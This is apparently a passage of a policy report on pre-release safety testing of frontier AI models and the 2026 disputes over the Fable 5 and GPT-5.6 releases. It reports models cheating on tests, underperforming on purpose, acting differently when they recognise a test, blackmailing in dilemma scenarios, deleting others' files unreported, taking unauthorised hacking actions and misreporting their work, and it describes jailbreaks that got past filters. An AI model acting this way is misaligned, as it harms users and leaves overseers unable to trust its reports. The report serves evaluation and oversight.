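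Hard tests can also become easy quickly. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". METR has a similar problem with tests of models' ability to do AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write in the title of their November update that these abilities "are getting harder to measure" (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Each new generation of models may need tests that take longer to build than any review window proposed so far.

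### What 1,000 trials without a failure show

Testing for rare failures has a limit that comes from arithmetic. Suppose that each time someone uses a model, there is a probability *p* that it does something seriously harmful. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

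*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If testers run 1,000 trials and see no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, they would see no failures less than 5% of the time. When there are many trials, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

If people use the model 10 million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 30,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but testers cannot tell from 1,000 clean trials. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, they would need about 30 million clean trials. They might manage that with short questions, but at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 30 million runs would cost about $5 billion.

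A behaviour's true rate can be above zero even when a published test result is 0%. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The improvement is clearly real, but how low we can say the new rate is depends on the number of cases tested. With 100 cases, the upper bound would be about 3%.

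Real trials are usually weaker evidence than the formula assumes, for several reasons:

- **The trials resemble one another.** Testers often write a few scenarios and vary the details. If 1,000 trials consist of 20 scenarios with 50 variations each, and the model treats all variations of a scenario alike, the testers really have 20 trials. The upper bound is then about 14%.
- **Users do other things.** The calculation applies to requests like those in the test. Customers will use the model in languages, programs and situations that the testers did not think of.
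- **Attackers search for failures.** Someone who finds one request that gets past the safeguards can repeat it thousands of times and share it with others, so an average over typical requests says little about determined misuse.
- **Testers miss failures.** If they notice only half of them, the upper bound doubles to about 0.6%.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, in which case even millions of trials could mislead.

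Short reviews are still good at catching common failures, even though they can't reliably rule out rare ones. If a model fails once in every 50 uses, testers who run 1,000 trials are almost certain to find the problem, and the developer can fix it before release.

### Questions that take longer than a month

Some risks depend on what people manage to do with a model, and testers cannot speed people up by renting more computers.

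One example is whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models, and the other 76 only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

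In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, so the trial showed no sign of a large benefit from AI. But so few people succeeded in either group that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation from the same success rates suggests that raising that chance to 90% would have required nearly 900 participants. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner.

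The trial lasted almost twice as long as the US review window, not counting recruitment, safety training and analysis. A shorter trial would probably have produced even fewer successes and an even less certain answer. Developers released new models while the trial was running, and the researchers published their results almost six months after it ended. By then, the models they had tested were no longer the best available. Governments can learn a lot from a trial like this about how to interpret quicker tests, but they can hardly use it to decide whether a particular model should go on sale.

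Political persuasion raises a similar problem, and here the short test produced the more alarming result. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with world championship debaters, professional canvassers and other people in nearly 19,000 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts and almost three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money for charity. Testers could run a similar experiment within a month if they had participants ready.

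*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people who used a researcher-built chatbot for their own purposes. After participants had four weeks to get to know the chatbot, it spent eight weeks secretly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This changed support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero on that measure. A single openly persuasive conversation, which other participants had at the end, changed support by 21 points.

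The difference seems mostly due to how rarely basic income came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the secret persuasion group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economics news story to the platform, but by the end 40% still had not seen a mention. A tester with 30 days would have had two days left after the familiarisation period, and would not have discovered any of this.

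Longer studies can therefore lower estimates of a model's danger as well as raise them. The experiment covered one policy and one fairly cautious style of persuasion, so it does not show that covert persuasion is always weak. But a government that relied only on tests of single conversations might overestimate the danger in everyday use.

### Would 14 or 90 days be better?

In 14 days, the period some companies reportedly wanted, a well-prepared tester could run its question sets, several simulated networks and a first round of attacks on the safeguards. UK AISI's four days on Zero Energy would fit easily. But testers would have little time to fix problems. If a harness was faulty or a model cheated as much as GPT-5.6 Sol did, they might have to report figures they did not trust.

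The main advantage of 30 days is that testers could repeat runs that went wrong, improve their elicitation, read more of the model's reasoning and retest a safeguard after the developer had repaired it. They would probably still have to choose which risks to study closely. How much they can cover depends as much on staff numbers as on time. UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, which is more than one a month, but the much smaller CAISI may be able to do considerably less testing in a month.

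In 90 days, testers could do much more retraining and study more deeply how a model behaves over long tasks. They could also run an eight-week trial with people, if they had already recruited the participants and obtained ethical approval. Ninety days would still be too short to run and analyze the 12-week persuasion experiment, or to build Zero Energy, which took UK AISI five months.

The benefits of a longer review also have to be weighed against how quickly the field moves. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 16% in 30 days and about 55% in 90. A 90-day review could therefore hold back one product while others overtook it. This is a strong argument for preparing tests in advance and keeping the review short.

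The extra time is worth more to people who defend computer systems. They have to use the model to find flaws, confirm them, write and test repairs, and get everyone to install them. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) warns that good test results do not guarantee success at this. The British government therefore held weekly sessions in which staff used frontier models to look for unknown flaws in its own public code. Within 14 days, an agency could find some flaws and repair the most urgent ones in software it controls. In 30 days it could do more of this, but it would often still be waiting for other organisations. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, which suggests that the longer window was closer to what defenders need.

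The order partly eases this problem, because trusted partners such as banks and software companies can keep making repairs until the public release. But some systems will stay vulnerable under any of these timetables. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Censys spent nine months tracking systems exposed to the internet and found that use of the oldest software versions "barely budged". The owners of those outdated systems had not installed existing repairs, so another 60 days would help them little.

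## Does a model behave in tests as it does in use?

A model's success in a capability test counts whether or not it recognised the test. Tests of tendencies are harder to interpret, because the tester wants to know what the model will do when it works for customers. If a model repairs software 500 times in tests without touching a neighbouring system, that is reassuring only if it would do the same in a real company. It might not if it had recognised the test, or if the developer had trained it on very similar cases. The tester may also have picked situations that seldom come up in practice.

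### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Tests often contain clues, such as an invented company, a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave or a job no customer would ask for. Recognising a test is harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem if the model behaves better for the tester than it would for a customer. Some models have also mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

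The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Researchers can also check how well a model distinguishes records of tests from records of real use, but a model that can tell them apart when asked may not do so while it works.

Counting how often a model writes that it is being tested misses some cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an examination of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In some tests, the translations indicated that the model had recognised the test, although it did not write this. The researchers confirmed the findings with other methods, but these case studies do not show how common the problem is.

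Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same test with and without the clues that reveal it is a test. They can also weaken the internal signals that go with this recognition. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, a case discussed in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, and some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. That suggests the ordinary tests made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was, though interfering with a model's internal activity can also disrupt it in other ways.

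### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also score below its ability on a test because of what a good score would lead to, which researchers call sandbagging. This mainly makes capability tests less reliable, since a dangerous model could look harmless.

To test whether models underperform on purpose, researchers ask them the same questions twice, the second time with a reason to do badly, such as a document explaining that developers will remove abilities from models that score too high. In experiments since 2024, several models scored clearly lower the second time. So models can underperform on purpose when given an explicit reason, but these experiments don't establish that they do so in ordinary tests.

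In a real review, nobody knows whether the model has a reason to underperform. Testers can look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard problems but fails easy ones of the same kind. If the developer allows it, they can also train the model on a few examples of the task. If its score then jumps, it probably had the ability already. However, low scores more often result from things like refusals or poor elicitation than from deliberate underperformance.

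### How often models cheat

Most of the recent figures on models' tendencies concern cheating, perhaps because it is easier to define than dishonesty or ambition. In July 2026 UK AISI published a study of cheating in its hacking tests. UK AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Another AI model read the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning, and flagged violations. UK AISI checked this monitor against examples that people had found, and treats the resulting figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases.

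UK AISI tested five models for cheating, and all five cheated. When it asked them afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

These results show that models misbehave openly in tests, so evaluation awareness does not hide all misbehaviour. The results may even overstate the problem, because a hacking exercise looks like a puzzle, and a model might take shortcuts in a puzzle that it would not take in a customer's network.

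The measured rate also depends heavily on the set-up. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% without the cheated passes. Telling the models not to cheat, and then threatening them with automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Stricter instructions increased the cheating rate for four models.

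An earlier NIST audit found cheating in only 0.3% of records from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. This figure is not directly comparable with Kouremetis's, because NIST counted all records and Kouremetis counted only passes. As a share of all attempts, about 15% in Kouremetis's study ended in a cheated pass. NIST used older data collected for other purposes, and warned that its figures reflected what its tool had detected and were not an absolute claim about any model.

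Most tests also use one agent at a time, whereas companies increasingly use teams of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, so a reviewer who tested only single agents would have missed most of the cheating. If the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. On new problems, with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

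### Gray Swan's tracker

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, gives the widest public comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

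GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is very unlikely to be chance, so testers can measure at least this tendency, and developers can evidently reduce it.

The smaller differences are less certain. The statistical uncertainty for Opus 5.5 ranges from 1.2% to 7.8%, which doesn't account for the choice of scenarios. The headline figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so each counts for 4 percentage points. If Gray Swan replaced a scenario in which GPT-6.2 Astra never cheats with one in which it always does, the model's rate would rise from 0.8% to 4.8%. That would be higher than both Claude models' rates if theirs stayed the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate would still be high after any single swap.

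An average can also hide how a model's cheating is spread across scenarios, which is what a customer most needs to know. A model with a rate of 4.1% might cheat every time in one scenario and almost never in the others, or occasionally in many. Gray Swan publishes results by environment, which helps customers tell these cases apart. The ranking also changes for other hazards. For example, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

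Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It does not publish the test items, to keep them out of training data.

### Training for the test

Anthropic's research shows why that secrecy is useful. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma, where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained it further in different ways and repeated the tests.

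| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behaviour | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of these explained dilemmas | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

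Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on advice did carry over to an audit of misaligned behaviour, where it produced the best overall result, even though the advice came from ordinary conversations in which the model took no actions itself. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

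The model trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas and the one trained on advice both scored about 1% on the original tests, so a reviewer who ran only those tests could not have told which had improved more generally. Similarly, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial product, partly on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

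A developer that knows a review's tests could get a good result without making its model much safer. This wouldn't require dishonesty, because developers normally create examples similar to the tests a model failed and train on them. The process is also becoming easier to automate. Anthropic has had Claude train other models, without human direction, to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception.

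Reviewers can reduce the problem by writing new scenarios for each review and withholding some of them from the developer. Keeping them secret is difficult if the model runs on the developer's servers, where staff may be able to read the test questions. Reviewers can also ask what training resembled the tests, but they need to ask about every stage of training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which two models with identical alignment training at the end could adopt different values, depending on documents they had trained on earlier.

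### More realistic tests

One response to evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to recognise by including working tools, untidy files and a task that a customer might really request. Such tests are slow to build. Their realism can also mislead the model into thinking its actions have real consequences, so the tester has to make sure those actions have none.

Another way to make tests realistic is to build them from real use. A tester takes the start of a task that an earlier model carried out for a customer, removes private information and lets the new model continue. This makes the opening as realistic as possible. But once the new model does something the earlier one didn't, the record no longer contains the right responses to its actions, and the tester has to simulate them.

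For an unreleased model, the best material is probably the developer's own records of internal deployment. Public complaints can also provide ideas. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labeled 43.4% of them "overeagerness" and only 6.0% reward hacking, which usually means cheating to satisfy a test or score. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about some problems than others, so the collection can't show how often each problem occurs. It does suggest that reviewers who concentrate on cheating may overlook more common complaints.

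### Reading a model's internal activity

A model may recognise a test without its output showing this, so testers would like to examine its internal state. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude Opus 4.6 has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first describes in words the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at a given moment. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the internal state.

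However, this training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so testers still have to check them in other ways. In one benchmark, AI agents did better with the tool than without it when investigating a model that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave.

Training a small detector for one kind of activity takes fewer resources. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies cheating and that detectors can pick it up in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.

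The need for such methods is growing because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

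Lindsey sees an urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read a model's internal activity, which implies that they are not yet a finished check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not rely on their tool alone. For now, a reviewer could use such methods to find suspicious test results and decide which records to read closely, but should not clear a model just because the methods found nothing. Outside reviewers would also need the model's parameters, or a developer willing to run the tools for them.

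### What a short review can conclude about tendencies

Within 30 days, prepared testers can find out whether a model often cheats, oversteps its instructions or misreports its work in the situations they try. They can also compare it with its predecessor on the same private scenarios. If the new model cheats in 40% of runs and the old one in 5%, the developer has a problem worth fixing before release, even if neither figure matches the rate in real use.

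Testers can also check how much a model's behaviour changes when a test looks more realistic. Suppose it deletes other people's files in 2 of 100 runs when the scenario is obviously artificial, and in 20 of 100 when the same scenario looks real. The lower figure is then a poor guide to what customers will see. If the two figures are similar, the testers have some reason to trust them, but the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

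A low rate in these tests does not predict the rate across all the ways people will use the model, and it may not hold for the model's successor. In its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research made such tests its second priority, behind research on how deceptive behaviour arises, because the tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

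## How did early government access work in 2026, and was it voluntary?

In June 2026 the US government intervened in the release of two frontier models. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 three days after launch, and it asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers before releasing it to the public. Anthropic had to comply with the controls, whereas OpenAI could legally have refused the request. But OpenAI received it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shutdown had shown that the government could restrict a frontier model.

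Both cases ended before officials completed the voluntary framework in August, so they show only how officials and companies behaved without settled rules, not whether the framework works.

### Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair software flaws. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with filters, smaller AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. When a filter detected one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

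Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use a model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough for it to detect them before many people used them.

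Researchers at Amazon, a major backer of Anthropic, then found a narrower jailbreak. Their prompts got past Fable 5's filters, and the model identified several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. CIO Dive reports that Amazon warned the government.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", as quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

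The government may have turned to compulsion only after persuasion failed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Those requests probably came before the letter.

Amazon's jailbreak was probably not dangerous in itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders took a similar view. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's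 research, said almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the government's action.

CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to the model's dangerous abilities were imminent. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak makes this fear more reasonable than Amazon's findings alone would.

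Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed on what makes a jailbreak serious. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach the model's most dangerous abilities. It considered Amazon's technique a case of this kind. After the dispute, it proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

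- how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can find or obtain it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would score high on at least the first two criteria.

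During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards on the version that had gone offline. But Anthropic had good reason to report the most favourable part of what CAISI told it.

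The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, but to a small group of known organisations, which is much easier to supervise than the general public.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6's release before Anthropic shut down its models, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). So fear of similar treatment can't fully explain why OpenAI cooperated.

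On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of partners. The source said they asked because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and the administration wanted to know that its safeguards were adequate.

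OpenAI started the limited preview on 26 June with roughly 20 customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners whose participation the company had shared with the government, which does not necessarily mean it asked for permission. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first. The records that the government later withheld from Protect Democracy support this second account, because they show officials clearing partners on 25 June, the day before the preview.

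OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, defenders and foreign partners. It agreed to a limited preview because it saw this as the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This suggests that OpenAI expected refusing to cause a longer delay.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead, and OpenAI announced the launch that night. By the next day OpenAI was expanding the preview globally, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

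A White House official denied that there had been any approval. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the government but did not describe them. The changes could have been to the model, its filters or the list of customers, so outsiders can't judge whether the extra two weeks made the release safer. Altman supported government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next round to go more smoothly.

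### What the government had tested before each launch

Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 describes a paid search for jailbreaks, tests by outside companies and UK AISI's testing of the model's filters, but it does not mention any US government test. CAISI could have seen the underlying model, since Anthropic had worked with US agencies on pre-release testing for nearly two years and launched Mythos 5 in collaboration with the government. But the published accounts give no sign that US officials tested Fable 5's filters before 9 June, even though the safety of the public version depended largely on those filters.

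The US government knew more about GPT-5.6 before its release. Officials were able to preview the model's abilities before 26 June, although a preview could mean anything from a demonstration to hands-on testing. Axios called CAISI's later tests "additional", which implies that someone in the government had already tested the model. Lutnick's concern on 24 June suggests that some agencies had not tested it.

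OpenAI had done far more testing than any agency could have done in two weeks. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had found flaws in the code of two web browsers but had not turned them into a complete working attack by itself. In 13 days, officials could check only some of this work and try their own ideas.

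Neither case followed the order's timetable, under which the government gets a model before the trusted partners do. OpenAI's partners were using GPT-5.6 while CAISI was still testing it. The government's known tests of Fable 5's safeguards came after the public had used the model for three days.

Both disputes were also mainly about misuse by people. UK AISI found a different problem in its hacking tests, where Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorised actions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and put malicious code into an open-source project. A filter designed to catch one jailbreak would do little about this kind of behaviour.

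### Releases after the framework

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first known frontier release after the framework was complete to raise serious concern about hacking. In early August, OpenAI slowed the release because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The official did not say that the government had asked for the delay.

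OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It gave access first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised the model to paying ChatGPT customers and programmers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses went first so that they could fix vulnerabilities. Only a small group of testers kept access to the most advanced hacking features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had called the staged release of GPT-5.6 a short-term step, but it used a similar arrangement for its next major model.

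The release came 27 days after the report of the delay, long enough for most of a 30-day review, but it is unclear whether one took place. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions internal and external jailbreak tests but not government testers, though the longer system card has a section on UK AISI's tests. American agencies may have tested the model and reported privately, so the lack of any mention of them is weak evidence that they didn't.

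OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests. It was better than GPT-6 Astra in some ways, such as being less lazy. But *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was also more deceptive and sometimes described its work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

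OpenAI made the decision itself. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also describes it as the company's choice, and neither account mentions a government request. The cancellation was presumably a commercial setback, since OpenAI dropped a product intended for ChatGPT and its programming tool shortly before its developer conference. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes stop a release without being forced to.

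The GPT-6.1 Astra case also shows a gap in the government's review. The model failed its developer's tests because of how it tended to behave, but the order's benchmark covers only hacking. The developer noticed the problem, though it had also written the standard, run the tests and decided what to do about the result. Another company could have set a lower standard and released a similar model.

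### Is this licensing in practice?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the president now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access to them and when the public can use them. No law explicitly gives him that role. The article treats the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks after the controls, OpenAI limited its own release at the government's request, and Altman described the change as "bad news" for people who had expected open access.

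Soon after the order and before Fable 5's launch, Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argued that the White House and a few large companies could together control access to a model indefinitely, because the order does not limit how long it can stay with trusted partners. The article argued that the companies might welcome this because they would gain legitimacy from the government's involvement and make it harder for smaller competitors to enter the market.

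The administration says that the order rules out compulsory licensing and that any tests or meetings are voluntary. This appears to be correct as a description of GPT-5.6's legal position, since no published order barred the launch and OpenAI had no licence that the government could revoke.

Officials sometimes talked as if the choice was not the companies' to make, though. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He also reportedly wanted GPT-5.6 "tested and approved". Both phrases sound more like a regulator's than an adviser's. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) newsletter of 18 June called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy".

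Whether OpenAI acted freely depends on what would have happened if it had refused, which nobody outside the government can know. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that developers can apparently release a model over officials' objections but know they might face legal and financial retaliation. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department, which had designated it a "supply chain risk" in February after it refused to drop limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Allies of the administration denied that this dispute influenced the controls on Fable 5, but even if they were right, other companies had reason to wonder whether it had.

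Fable 5 provides the strongest evidence of licensing. From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic could not legally give foreigners access without the government's agreement, and it could not serve Americans without a way to tell them from foreigners, so in effect it needed permission to sell its product. But the government imposed this requirement on two models after their launch, not on every developer before release.

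Just Security's prediction of indefinite control fits the cases less well. GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days, and OpenAI openly disliked the arrangement that was supposed to benefit it. Mythos 5 did stay with selected partners, but Anthropic had chosen that restriction itself. Anthropic then had to get the government's approval to restore access, and it was still coordinating with officials on adding more partners after the controls ended.

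Early government access was legally voluntary, but that description leaves out much of the pressure on companies. The later releases weaken the case for calling the whole arrangement a licence, because OpenAI made the known decisions to delay GPT-6 Astra and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. This evidence is not conclusive, since the framework is secret and the government's part in those releases is mostly unknown.

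### The case for acting fast

There is a serious security argument for the government's controls. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but attackers will still know about any flaws they have already found with it. If Amazon's technique had been the first step towards a universal jailbreak, a few days of delay could have allowed a lot of damage. Officials did not have time for a full investigation, and they could reverse the controls later, as they did after 18 days.

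The Center for American Progress accepts part of this argument, conceding that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects that a president can use this power in secret, without clear limits or court review.

Export controls were badly suited to the danger, however, because they restrict foreigners, and a jailbreak works for anyone, including American criminals. Under the letter's literal terms, Americans could have kept using the supposedly unsafe model. They lost access only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. A narrower order to repair the filter, or to suspend accounts that used the technique, might have dealt with Amazon's finding with much less disruption.

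The shutdown also took a useful model away from people who defend computer systems. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that universities, hospitals and banks learned without warning that a government decision could cut off their access to an important supplier. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

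The security case for the GPT-5.6 preview is stronger. The preview delayed the public release by about two weeks, which gave some defenders a head start and let CAISI test the model first. It did not require anyone to shut down a product customers already relied on. Its main weakness was that nobody published the terms.

### De Mooy's five questions

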